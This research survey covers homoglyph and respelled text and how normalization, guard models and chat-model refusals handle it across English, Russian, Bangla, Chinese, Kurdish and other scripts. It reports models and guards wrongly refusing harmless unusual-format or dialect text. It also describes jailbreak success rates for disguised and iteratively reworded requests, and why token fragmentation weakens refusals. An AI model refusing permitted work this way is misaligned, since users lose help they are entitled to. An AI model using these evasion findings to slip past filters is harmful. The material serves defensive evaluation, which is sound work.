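A brief search of system cards and evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found no separate refusal rate for look-alike text in a frontier model. The closest figures cover disguised text more broadly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, each disguised in six fixed ways, including encodings, ciphers and role-play. An answer counted as harmful only if at least two of three judge models rated it so, because a single judge tends to misclassify answers that merely begin in a cooperative tone. Opus 4.8 gave 85 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts (0.18%), and Fable 5 gave 21 (0.04%).

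These rates are far below the 34% for GPT-4 in 2023, although the requests and scoring differ. Rewording worked much better than fixed disguises. An attacking model that could revise its prompt after each refusal succeeded on up to 11.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5. Franco did not separate refusals from misreadings, so the low rates for fixed disguises do not prove that the models recognized every request.

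OpenAI has trained its recent models against attacks that other models generate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the chat model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which makes it harder for the model to pass by memorizing familiar tricks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither figure is specific to look-alike characters.

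Developers could add look-alike examples to refusal training, but they can't cover every disguise. They could instead train the model to consider what a request means before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before responding. If the model restates a disguised request in plain words while reasoning, it can apply the rules to those words. This could plausibly help with look-alike text, but the search found no test of it and no experiment that measured refusals before and after training on look-alikes.

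Broader refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports an example from multilingual safety training. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the first stage reduced unsafe answers from 22.1% to 1.6% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 8.0% to 20.5%. Most of the added refusals were partial or hedged.

Chat models may already refuse some harmless text because its format is unusual. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) found that a Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless inputs in a test of unusual formats. The paper suggests that ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining, the reverse of the mismatch that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. A model trained this way could learn to refuse ciphers regardless of their content.

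In paultendo's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read altered contracts without difficulty but refused every contract surrounded by look-alike gibberish, even when the contract itself was in plain spelling. Anthropic's service returned the refusal as a status code, so a separate classifier may have caused it. GPT-5.2 analysed the same documents normally. Maddula's test included no harmless requests, so it could not detect mistaken refusals like these, and a model that refused all look-alike text would have received a perfect safety score.

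## Tests of normalization and other defences

A developer can convert disguised text back to ordinary characters before a model or filter reads it, instead of training the model to cope with the disguise. By 2022, researchers had built a normalizer that needed little compute and restored hate-speech classifiers to their usual performance on text with altered characters. They recommended using it alongside retraining, which handles changes of wording better.

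Choosing a normalization method is difficult because NFKC leaves Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged, while Unicode confusable skeletons also alter genuine Russian text. A good test would measure how much disguised text a method restores and how much ordinary text it damages, but most published tests do not measure the damage.

### Three methods on one sentence

The sentence below has a Cyrillic р in "рay", a mathematical bold b, the Russian name of Moscow and a version number. Phonetic transliteration, the last method in the table, replaces each non-Latin letter with Latin letters for the same sound.

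| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Then рay the 𝐛ank in Москва with v1.5 |
| NFKC | Then рay the bank in Москва with v1.5 |
| Unicode skeleton | Then pay the bank in Mocĸвa with vl.5 |
| Skeleton table, applied only to non-ASCII characters | Then pay the bank in Mocĸвa with v1.5 |
| NFKC, then phonetic transliteration | Then ray the bank in Moskva with v1.5 |

NFKC repairs only the bold letter. The "рay" in its output still starts with a Cyrillic letter, so a search for "pay" fails.

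The skeleton repairs both disguised words but turns the version number into "vl.5", with a lowercase L. It would also turn "from" into "frorn", because Unicode's table treats m as a look-alike of r followed by n. The open-source library translit, which cleans up Unicode text, avoids this by leaving ASCII characters alone, so it preserves names such as "gpt-4o" and "Llama-3.1-70B". It still garbles "Москва" (Moscow). Four of the six letters become the Latin letters they resemble, к becomes a letter from older Greenlandic spelling, and в stays Cyrillic.

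Phonetic transliteration turns "Москва" into a readable "Moskva", which is useful in a search index, but it also turns "рay" into "ray" because the Cyrillic р is pronounced like an r. This is worse than leaving the word unrepaired, because "ray" is an English word and a spelling check would not catch it.

Some AI software simply deletes every non-ASCII character. translit's documentation gives the example of "Привет мир" ("hello world"), of which only the space remains.

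### How much disguised text each method restores

Creanga and Dinu tested two defences for their AI-text detector. At a substitution rate of 20%, 41% of the altered texts escaped detection. NFKC normalization left that share unchanged, while a table that converted common look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. They could choose the table to suit a known attack, so 2% is probably close to the best case.

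The largest comparison is *Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline*, a benchmark of eight preprocessing tools, two implementations of Unicode's table and seven normalization baselines. According to translit's *Adversarial-Text Defense*, it covers six kinds of altered text and three tasks (judging sentiment, toxicity and news topic), with two small classifiers. Its main measure is exact match recovery, or XMR:

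XMR = share of texts t for which P(C(t)) = P(t)

Here C is the alteration and P is the cleaning tool. A text counts as recovered if the tool gives the same output for the altered version as for the original. Comparing the two outputs avoids penalizing a tool that, for example, lowercases everything.

The phonetic tools scored about 0.49 on look-alikes. This is roughly what one would expect for Cyrillic, where а, е and о match the Latin letters in both shape and sound, but р, с and х match only in shape. NFC and NFKC gave no protection, and neither did ftfy, a popular program for repairing badly decoded text. The phonetic tool unidecode lowered the classifiers' accuracy on text with invisible characters because it turned those characters into visible ones.

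translit had a perfect score of 1.000, but only on 17 Cyrillic and 19 Greek pairs that its table already contained. The library now has a new name, disarm, and its newer documentation calls a perfect score on such a small set a sanity check. It reports a broader test with 1,314 characters whose skeleton is a single Latin letter:

| Method | XMR |
|---|---|
| NFKC | 0.103 |
| Four phonetic tools | at most 0.187 |
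| disarm, two settings | 0.634 and 0.682 |
| Unicode skeleton | 1.000 |

The skeleton's score is necessarily perfect, since the test took its substitutions from the same table. The lower score for disarm is compatible with the claim that it neutralizes about 95% of these characters, because XMR counts a text as a failure if even one letter is wrong. If a text has nine altered letters and the tool repairs each with 95% probability, it gets all nine right only 63% of the time. The 95% figure is more relevant to a filter looking for one disguised word.

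A larger flaw for anyone cleaning a corpus is that a tool that deleted every text would score 1.000 on XMR, because the altered and original versions would both end up empty. A tool that garbled all Russian text in a consistent way would not lose points either. The benchmark partly compensates by also measuring how well the classifiers work on the cleaned text. Cleaning that preserved capitals fully restored their accuracy, while a version that also lowercased the text lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on models that distinguish capitals.

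These results come from the documentation of the tool that did best, so the independent test by Creanga and Dinu is useful support. Both sets of results show that a table works well when it contains the letters in use.

Disguises in real messages are harder to reverse. disarm's *Threat Model* cites a test on phishing messages in which looking up each character in a table, as disarm does, restored only about 35% of the altered words. A model that also considered the surrounding characters restored about 96%. The 35% figure is a better guide to how disarm would perform on spam than any score on substitutions drawn from a table.

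### A table of 47 pairs against Unicode's list

Shill and Nandi (2026) also measured damage in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, using nine AI-text detectors and two collections of human- and machine-written English, RAID and DetectRL. Their cleaning program strips zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes and applies NFKC. They ran it once with a hand-made table of 47 pairs and once with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's confusables list that map to an ASCII character.

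| Measure | 47 pairs | 1,861 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substituted characters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detection of look-alike text in RAID, relative to plain text | 86% to 104% | 80% to 105% |
| Detectors that wrongly flag more unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

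Shill and Nandi conclude that the larger table is worse. On balance, that is right for RAID, where the larger table lowered detection by 4 to 13 percentage points for four detectors and raised it slightly for three. The larger table may not have caused all the extra false accusations. The run with 1,861 entries repaired text with added spaces about as well as a separate run that collapsed repeated spaces, so it apparently collapsed them too. In the separate run, collapsing spaces was enough to raise false accusations for one detector.

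The small table also had an advantage on RAID, because Shill and Nandi built it around the characters that RAID's attack uses. It missed 38% of the substitutions in DetectRL, whose attack uses other characters. A short table is the better choice for developers who know which look-alikes to expect, but few people cleaning a web crawl know this in advance.

RAID replaces a capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, but the 47-pair table contains only the Greek one, so only 31% of the documents were restored exactly. This barely affected the detectors, since the restored documents were still almost identical to the originals. An exact word list, however, would miss any insult in which the writer had replaced a capital I with the Cyrillic letter.

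Another gap, which the study's title refers to, is that most robustness tests alter only the machine-written texts. Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts. When they inserted zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98% of human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Cleaning the texts brought the rate back to 1%. Normalization can therefore prevent false alarms as well as misses, which matters for a corpus filter because people often leave odd characters in a page by accident.

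### Look-alikes missing from Unicode's table

No table of look-alike characters is complete. ShamFinder, a 2019 tool for finding spoofed domain names, compared characters by their pixels and found 351 look-alikes of Latin letters, while Unicode's list had 141. That is far below disarm's 1,314, probably because domain names exclude most styled letters. A 2026 search reported 793 more candidates that Unicode's list lacks. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) claimed the most, using a neural network to find more than 8,000 look-alikes. disarm's developers checked about 4,859 of those that are letters and found only 11% in Unicode's table.

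The 2020 paper tested its method on 2,000 pairs of characters, half of them true look-alikes. True look-alikes are far rarer among all possible pairs, so even a small error rate could fill the results with false candidates, as happened with the Cherokee pages. The paper's result therefore does not show that the table is missing 89% of its entries. Someone has to check the candidates before adding them, because a careless addition damages ordinary text, as the test with 1,861 entries showed.

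Most of the missing characters are also unlikely to matter much. A look-alike works only if the reader's device can display it, and the disguised tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected in 2022 relied mainly on a few Cyrillic letters that any reasonable table contains. Omitting the Cyrillic І did more harm in RAID than omitting thousands of obscure characters would have. For a corpus filter, it makes sense to check a table against look-alikes found in the crawl before adding to it.

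*Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription software, mentions a second Unicode list, intentional.txt, as a possible compromise. It lists characters that are often identical in typefaces with a harmonized design. It should cause fewer odd matches than the full table, but Shill and Nandi did not test it.

Tables that map one character at a time also miss letter pairs that resemble a single letter, such as "rn" for m, "cl" for d and "vv" for w. None of these are handled by disarm. Unicode's skeleton catches "rn", but only by rewriting every m as "rn".

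### Script flags, rewriting and images

A mixed-script flag marks text without restoring the original letters, so any damage depends on what the developer does with the flagged text. Discarding it would lose "μm" and many Russian product names. Sending it to a slower, better method would lose nothing and would avoid running that method on all the text. The flag would still miss the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре", which a confusables table correctly converts to the Latin "scope".

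No one knows how often such flags are wrong on real text. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo compares the main detection systems and finds that each system's developers test on their own examples, and that there is no shared labelled collection for comparing detection rates.

Language models can normalize text using context instead of tables. Cooper et al. (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, had GPT-4o-mini normalize disguised tweets in two ways. In the indirect method, a marker replaced each non-Latin character and the model filled in the missing characters. In the direct method, the model decided which characters to replace with Latin letters. The normalized tweets had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.91 with the indirect method and 0.96 with the direct one.

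Cosine similarity compares two texts after a program has turned each into a list of numbers, or vector. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It sounds like a success rate but isn't one. Take the simplest kind of vector, a count of each word. Two 25-word tweets that differ in one word, with no repetitions, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The wrong word could be "the", or it could be the insult, and the score would be the same. A classifier would notice only the insult. A reader who wants to know whether the method helps moderation needs the number of hateful tweets that a classifier catches before and after rewriting, along with the number of harmless tweets that it flags.

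The 0.96 is good evidence that the model can usually recover the wording, but a model that can change any word may change the wrong ones. Shill and Nandi tested more drastic rewriting by having a program paraphrase each document five times before a detector scored it. On unaltered text, the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser had overwritten the style that the detector relied on. Correcting letters is a much lighter change, but a model might also soften an insult while repairing its spelling, and a filter would then pass the page.

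Reading text as an image reveals many disguised words without a table of confusable characters, but real Russian words such as "сор" can then be mistaken for English ones, so the software needs context to tell them apart. Attackers can also target the text-recognition software. Researchers have shown that small visual changes can make it misread words that people still read easily, and that this can work even on printed paper. Rendering every page of a crawl would also take far more computation than looking up its characters.

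### Training on altered text

The remaining option is to leave the altered characters in the text and train the model to read them. The clearest measurement comes from *DeBERTa-ConPara*, which tested an AI-text detector at a threshold where it flags 1% of human-written texts. When trained on normalized text and tested on raw text, the detector caught 11% of machine-written texts with look-alike characters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. When the altered examples were left in the training data, it caught 86% and 74%. When it was trained on raw data and its input was normalized at the time of use, it caught 97% of both, the same as for unaltered text.

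Training therefore recovered most of the loss, and cleaning recovered the rest. Cleaning also has no effect on text without odd characters. On two English collections with no such characters, the detector's results were the same to four decimal places with and without cleaning.

More altered training data brought little further benefit. With about six times as many examples, all from RAID, the detector caught 0.55 percentage points more of RAID's machine-written texts but 3.4 points fewer of those in another collection, MAGE. The developers reasonably kept the smaller training set, since the extra examples had mostly fitted the detector to RAID.

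*Baszta*, the Polish safety classifier, also combines the two approaches. Its developers trained it on several kinds of altered text, and adding a cleaning step at the time of use still raised its average score on altered prompts by 6.9 points and cut the number of changed predictions by two thirds. Those figures cover all the alterations together, so the effect for look-alikes alone could be larger or smaller.

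### Where in the pipeline to normalize

A developer can normalize the corpus itself, normalize only a temporary copy that the filter reads, or have the filter check both the raw and the normalized text. This choice matters at least as much as which normalization table the developer uses.

**Normalizing the corpus** is the simplest option, but it permanently erases distinctions between characters. According to paultendo, the designers of the programming language Rust chose NFC over NFKC because mathematicians need the distinct symbols that NFKC merges. Replacing characters using a look-alike table would also garble Russian text, unless the developer applied the table only to English pages.

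Normalizing the training data has a less obvious cost, which *DeBERTa-ConPara* measured by varying the two steps separately:

| Training text | Text at use | Machine-written texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |

RAID contains each article in a plain version and several altered ones. Normalization turned many altered versions into exact copies of the plain one, and deduplication then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, this removed 35.4%. The detector's remaining training data contained no disguised words, and it performed poorly when users supplied one.

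The developers trained each version in the table only once. When they repeated the training of one version three times, its results on this measure spanned 10.7 points, so the bottom row's two-point lead over normalizing at both stages could easily be luck. The drop to 79.5% is larger than that spread, and nearly all of it comes from look-alikes and zero-width spaces, so the effect of the mismatch is very probably real.

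A language model trained on a normalized corpus would be in the same position as the detector in the top row whenever a user sent it a raw prompt in look-alike letters. It is unclear how far the result carries over, since a large model with ordinary web text in its training data would have other ways to work out the word. Still, the result suggests that a developer who normalizes a corpus should normalize prompts too, although users then couldn't ask about a superscript or a Cyrillic а.

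**Normalizing only the filter's copy** avoids most of this. The filter uses the folded text only to decide whether to keep a page, and the model trains on the original. For chat systems, translit's documentation similarly recommends matching the folded text against a policy and giving the original to the model that answers.

Replacing look-alike characters takes little computing time. disarm transliterates Cyrillic text at about 106 million characters a second, and look-alike replacement is a similar table lookup. At that speed, a single process would take about two and a half hours to handle a trillion characters. A language model rewriting the same text would have to generate every character again.

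The word list has to go through the same folding as the pages, as with the biology terms that contain Greek letters. Folding everything towards Latin also turns some Russian words into English ones, so that "сор" matches an entry for "cop". The library can fold towards Cyrillic instead, with about 1,369 mappings compared with 2,063 for Latin, according to translit's *Confusable Detection*. A program could choose the direction by each page's main script, but it would choose wrongly for an English post written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

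The same temporary copy could help find duplicates. Comparing folded pages would match a disguised page to its plain original, a match that FineWeb's method misses when the page is heavily altered. The developer could then keep the plain version instead of choosing one at random.

**Checking raw and normalized text together** protects against errors in the folding. The raw check still catches a Russian insult that folding has garbled, and the normalized check catches an English insult written with a Cyrillic а. A filter that discards a page if either check flags it misses only the pages that both checks miss, so its miss rate can't exceed the lower of their two miss rates. Its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of their false-alarm rates. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, the combination wrongly flags between 1% and 2%.

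The difference between the raw and folded versions of a text is itself a clue that the text is disguised. Shill and Nandi describe a detector by Sai Teja and colleagues (2025) that passes this difference to a classifier along with the text. For a web crawl, language identification seems a natural place to try it. A page that scores poorly as English when raw and highly when folded is probably disguised English. A Russian page should score poorly both times, because many of its letters have no Latin lookalike. The filter could then apply its English rules and word lists to the disguised page instead of discarding it or sending it to the Russian collection.

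A page written in fancy letters might still be a harmless birthday greeting, so after folding the text into ordinary letters, the developer still needs a rule or classifier to judge it. C4's word list can catch a disguised slur once the text is folded. FineWeb has no list of offensive words, so folding would change the stop-word count, the language score and the search for duplicates but leave the slur in the data.

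## Evidence from languages other than English

Folding look-alikes into Latin letters relies on the assumption that the Latin letter is correct and the other one is a disguise, which is reasonable for English. In Chechen, Kurdish or Berber, though, a look-alike is often a substitute for a letter missing from the writer's keyboard, and a filter that treats it as a disguise will damage or discard legitimate text. Filters also miss harmful text in languages other than English, often because their training data contained little text in the forms that people write.

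### Letters missing from the keyboard

The palochka is a letter in the Cyrillic alphabets of Chechen, Ingush, Avar and several other languages of the Caucasus. It looks like a capital I and usually changes the sound of the consonant before it. It entered these alphabets in the late 1930s as the digit 1, which people could type on a Russian typewriter. Unicode now has a capital palochka (U+04C0) and a lowercase one (U+04CF), but most keyboards have neither, so people still type the digit 1 or a Latin I. The website of Ingushetia's parliament, for example, uses the digit.

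Berber languages such as Kabyle have a similar problem in the Latin alphabet. Their standard spelling includes ɣ (U+0263) and ɛ (U+025B), Latin letters modelled on Greek ones, but people online commonly type the Greek γ and ε instead. For the capital Ɛ they use a Greek sigma, Σ, because a Greek capital epsilon looks exactly like a Latin E.

Sorani Kurdish has its own version of the Arabic alphabet, but its speakers sometimes write it with standard Arabic letters. For example, they replace the Kurdish vowel ە with ة, an Arabic letter with the same outline plus two dots.

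The two simplest defences treat these spellings as follows:

| Spelling | Mixed-script flag | Unicode skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Chechen йо1 ("girl") with the digit 1 | Not flagged | Matches the correct йоӀ, but both become "йol" |
| Chechen йоI with a Latin I | Flagged | Matches the correct йоӀ, but both become "йol" |
| Berber aγyul ("donkey") with a Greek gamma | Flagged | Matches the correct aɣyul, but both become "ayyul" |
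| Kurdish with ة for ە | Not flagged | No match, and the correct ە becomes a Latin o |

Whether a word is flagged as mixed-script depends on which substitute character the writer chose, and the flag doesn't indicate intent. Because ɣ is common in Berber, a filter that discarded pages with many mixed-script words could remove a Berber page typed with Greek letters and keep the same page typed correctly.

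The skeleton works better as a search key than as replacement text, since it matches three of the four spellings to the correct one. Replacing the text with it would corrupt Berber, which also has an ordinary y, so "ayyul" no longer shows which y was a gamma. Leaving ASCII characters unchanged protects version numbers in English but makes matching worse for Chechen. The digit in "йо1" stays a digit while the real palochka becomes an l, so the two spellings no longer match.

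Typing the digit 1 in place of the palochka also affects tokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer separates digits from letters before it applies any merges, so it splits "Г1алг1ай" (Ingush) into at least five pieces, but it can treat the spelling with real palochkas as one word.

A language identifier may learn the substitute as the normal spelling. Caswell and colleagues warned that their model might handle the correct palochka poorly because its Chechen training data used the digit. In that case, the filter is more likely to mislabel a page typed carefully on a Chechen keyboard than one that uses the digit.

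Some substitutions are based on sound. *DATASHI* (2026) describes a parallel corpus of English and Tashlhiyt, a Berber language of Morocco, and converts informal spellings such as 7 for ḥ and "gh" for ɣ into standard letters. These spellings come from French and from Arabic chat. Informal writers also divide words differently and write down sound changes that the standard spelling ignores, so replacing characters one at a time would not fully standardize their text.

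A guard model may treat words that contain digits as leetspeak. Llama Guard 3 8B often flagged harmless English leetspeak, so it could plausibly also flag harmless Chechen or Tashlhiyt text written with digits, though none of the guard tests covers either language.

### Look-alikes within the Arabic script

Mixed-script checks can't detect a substitution when both characters belong to the same script. In *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script*, Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022) show six ways to encode the Arabic word for "leader". Four of them look identical on screen, but NFC merges only two of those four. One of the two it doesn't merge uses the Persian letter yeh (U+06CC) in place of the Arabic yeh (U+064A). The remaining two of the six spellings look identical to each other but differ from the first four by having extra dots in the middle of the word.

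The number of Arabic-script characters in Unicode grew from 169 in 1991 to more than 440, mostly to support the many languages other than Arabic that use the script. Adding new letters is slow. Unicode took two years to add one missing letter for Torwali, a language of northern Pakistan, and keyboards and fonts take even longer to support new letters. Doctor and colleagues found that input methods and converters often use a look-alike from another language's alphabet in the meantime.

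The right way to repair confusable characters depends on the language. In Arabic, the letter waw can carry a vowel mark called damma, and the pair looks identical to a single letter (U+06C7) in the Uyghur, Kazakh and Uzbek versions of the script. Replacing the pair with the single letter is correct in Uyghur but wrong in Arabic. A program therefore has to identify the language before it repairs the spelling, and unusual spelling makes the language harder to identify.

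Doctor and colleagues used separate rules for each language and obtained statistically significant improvements in translation and language modelling for all eight languages they tested, in most conditions. This is direct evidence that look-alikes within a script harm language models in ordinary use, but it doesn't show any effect on safety.

### How well script normalization works

In *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities*, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023) studied eight languages, including Kurdish, Sindhi and Kashmiri, whose speakers often write with the letters of a dominant neighbouring language (Persian, Arabic or Urdu). They had little real text of this kind, so they generated it with a program that replaced letters in clean sentences with substitutes of similar shape or sound. They then trained a small neural network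 to "translate" the altered sentences back.

The substitutions lowered the F1 score of fastText, the language identifier that FineWeb uses, from 0.69 on clean text to 0.56 at a noise level of 40% and 0.37 at 100%. The score on clean text is low partly because fastText does not cover all of the languages. A crawler that relied on such a classifier would label many pages with these substitutions as the wrong language or drop them for a low confidence score.

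Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos trained language identifiers on altered text and reached 0.89 to 0.93 on it, while the same kind of identifier scored 0.51 on clean text. They attribute the low score to a small training set, but the sets of altered sentences were no larger. Garbling a text should not make its language easier to recognize, so the artificial substitutions probably left a recognizable pattern for each language. If so, the high scores would not carry over to real writing.

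They also had a translation model translate sentences into English before and after normalization. The scores below use chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation (100 is a perfect match):

| Language | Letters used | Usual spelling | Altered | Altered, then normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | Urdu | 56.0 | 27.6 | 49.5 |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | 56.0 | 24.3 | 50.6 |
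| Sorani Kurdish | Persian | 45.8 | 25.4 | 46.7 |
| Kashmiri | Urdu | 55.7 | 55.1 | 36.0 |

Normalization recovered most of the lost translation quality for Sindhi and Sorani. (The two Sorani scores for the usual spelling cover the same sentences and should be equal, so at least one is probably a misprint.) The altered spelling had hardly affected the Kashmiri translation, but the normalizer introduced errors that made it much worse.

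The pattern was similar when Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos compared normalized sentences directly with the clean originals. In five of 12 combinations of language and script, the altered text matched the originals better than the normalized text did. These were mostly pairs of very similar alphabets, where there was little to repair. A developer should therefore check that the spelling is causing harm before normalizing a whole corpus.

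The only test on real writing used 100 Sorani sentences from social media that native speakers had corrected by hand. Normalization raised the chrF score against the corrected text from 38.4 to 69.6 for sentences in Persian letters, and from 19.4 to 65.2 for those in Arabic letters. The sample was small, and many errors remained after normalization.

### Guard models and written forms of Bangla

The best evidence on harmful text that filters miss comes from Bangla, which has about 250 million speakers. Bangla has its own script, but people also write it in Latin letters or mix in words from other languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested the same 2,049 prompts in three forms. The code-mixed form replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

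| Guard | Misses: Bangla script | Misses: code-mixed | Misses: Latin letters | False alarms: Bangla script | False alarms: code-mixed | False alarms: Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57% | 60% | 52% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 35% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 32% | 63% | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The multilingual models PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer in Latin letters, but its false alarms rose twentyfold, so it seems to have reacted partly to the spelling.

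The miss rates include prompts that are insulting but don't ask for harmful help, which some guards may not be meant to catch. For the most severe requests alone, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 16% to 45% and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%, while Llama Guard's stayed at 37%.

The false-alarm rates come from an unusually easy set of harmless prompts. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints that a program generated from product reviews. Llama Guard flagged about 138 safe prompts in Latin letters, so at least 16 of those were customer complaints. Harmless questions about medicine or crime would probably cause more false alarms.

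Kabir and colleagues' own classifier missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in every form, but the complaints also inflate this result, because the classifier's training data contained complaints made from the same templates. Their training comparison is more informative. A version trained only on Bangla script had an average F1 of 87 out of 100 on that script but 39 on Latin letters, while a version trained only on Latin letters had 80 on Latin letters and 45 on Bangla script. Training on all three forms gave at least 84 on each. A small classifier evidently does not transfer what it learns in one script to another.

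For chat models, the average again combines two opposite effects. Six models complied with 36% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 34% in Latin letters. The fall came from Command A+, whose rate dropped from 32% to 18%, and TigerLLM, whose rate dropped from 40% to 22%. These two models also answered few of the merely offensive prompts appropriately in Latin letters, which suggests that they could not read them. The other four models complied more often in Latin letters, with their average rising from 36% to 41%. Two automated judges agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a model had complied, and a third model settled most disputes, so small differences are unreliable.

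### BanglaVeilGuard

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) covers six written forms of Bangla: standard Bangla, Bangla in Latin letters, Bangla in Latin letters with English nouns ("Banglish"), Bangla script with English nouns, misspelled Bangla and regional dialect. Hassan and Hossain held out 354 of their 2,366 prompts for testing.

Hassan and Hossain's guard is a small classifier that receives the raw prompt and several normalized versions of it. One version is normalized with NFKC and has zero-width characters removed, while others add Bangla equivalents for common romanized words or correct frequent misspellings. Hassan and Hossain did not test the guard without the normalized versions, so it is unknown how much those versions contribute.

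| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron-SG-8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |

BanglaVeilGuard had the advantage of training on prompts from the same sources, altered by the same rules. Its 20% false-alarm rate also excludes prompts that it held for review as uncertain. Counting those, it kept about 42% of harmless prompts from reaching the chat model.

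The rate of wrongful refusals depended on how users wrote. In the run with TigerLLM-1B, the guard refused 27% of harmless prompts in Latin letters, 33% in standard Bangla, 43% in misspelled Bangla and 61% in dialect. The dialect prompts came from a separate collection made for hate-speech research, so their subject matter may explain part of the difference. Even so, a guard that refuses most harmless dialect prompts would be of little use to people who write in dialect.

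Most of the other results seem to come from 186 prompts, not the stated 354. Two of the chat models never refused anything, so their accuracy should equal the share of harmless prompts, which is 42.4% in the held-out set. Hassan and Hossain report 48.4%, which is 90 out of 186. Their confidence intervals also fit 16 unsafe prompts per form, fewer than the held-out set contains for most forms. The lead over the other two guards is large enough to hold even with the smaller sample, but comparisons between written forms are weak. For example, a 73% refusal rate for dialect with three other models is 11 prompts out of 15.

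The study also reports that Claude Opus 4.8, without the guard, failed on 93.8% of unsafe prompts. In Franco's English tests, the same model almost never gave harmful answers to disguised requests. The scoring probably explains much of the gap. A program counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, and a limit of 128 tokens cut many answers short. Some prompts labelled unsafe are mild. One printed example is only a question about whether the model has protections against leaking its instructions, and a polite answer would count as a successful attack.

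### Phonetic spelling and tokenization

Unlike look-alikes, romanization and phonetic spelling visibly change the letters, so a reader has to sound out the word or know the convention. NFKC and Unicode's confusables table don't help with such text because its letters are ordinary ones. The Bangla results therefore show how guards handle unfamiliar spelling in general, not how they handle confusables.

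One group of researchers argues, in work from 2025 revised in April 2026, that all respellings that break up tokens weaken refusals for the same reason. They tested prompts that mix languages and use phonetic spellings like those in text messages. Models still interpreted these prompts correctly but were less likely to refuse them, and this was true of models as recent as Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers concluded that respelling splits the words that would normally trigger a refusal into harmless-looking fragments, which have less influence on the answer.

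They also compared the models' internal activations for respelled and ordinary prompts. The activations were similar in the early layers but diverged after a certain depth. Training a model to give the same output for both versions restored the similarity. This fits the hypothesis of mismatched generalization.

The evidence that tokenization in particular weakens refusals is less complete, because respelling changes both the letters and the tokens and so can't show which matters. The attack by Geh and colleagues is clearer evidence because it changed only how the text was divided into tokens. Together, the two results make it plausible that look-alikes weaken refusals through their tokens. But in Maddula's test, Cyrillic look-alikes hardly reduced the small chat models' likelihood of refusing, so fragmented tokens alone are evidently not always enough.

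### Disguised Chinese text

Chinese writers can disguise a word by sound, replacing a character with another that has the same pronunciation, or by appearance, for example by writing the two halves of a character as separate characters. Splitting 好 (good) this way produces 女子, which is also a word meaning "woman".

*RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models can undo a mixture of these methods. The researchers wrote 600 artificial messages like those that direct people to fraudulent or pornographic websites, and a program disguised each in six ways. The disguises included homophones, look-alikes, split characters, emoji codes and altered web addresses. The models had to recover the original message, its purpose and the address from each of the 3,600 results.

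The best model identified the right address in 95.2% of cases and the worst in 35.2%. With a gap that large, a chat model could easily understand a message that a weaker guard model could not. But the models only had to restore the text, not decide whether to block it. The *SinoGlyphBench* results suggest that a high restoration score does not guarantee good filtering.

Liu and colleagues combined visual and phonetic tricks in some of the disguises, so their overall scores don't measure look-alikes alone. One of the six disguises consists of confusable characters in the address, and separate results for it would be the closest measure. Much of the related Chinese work they cite concerns homophones, coded expressions or jargon.

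### Which scripts the tests cover

Look-alikes and safety decisions seldom appear in the same test outside English:

| Language | Visual look-alikes tested | Safety decisions tested | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla | No | Yes | Yes, by written form |
| Chinese (*SinoGlyphBench*) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese (*RiskChainBench*) | Yes, mixed with other disguises | No, for the messages | No |
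| Russian (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) | Mixed with other changes | Yes | Yes |
| Kurdish, Sindhi, Kashmiri | Yes, mixed with sound-based substitutes | No | No |
| Chechen, Berber | No | No | No |

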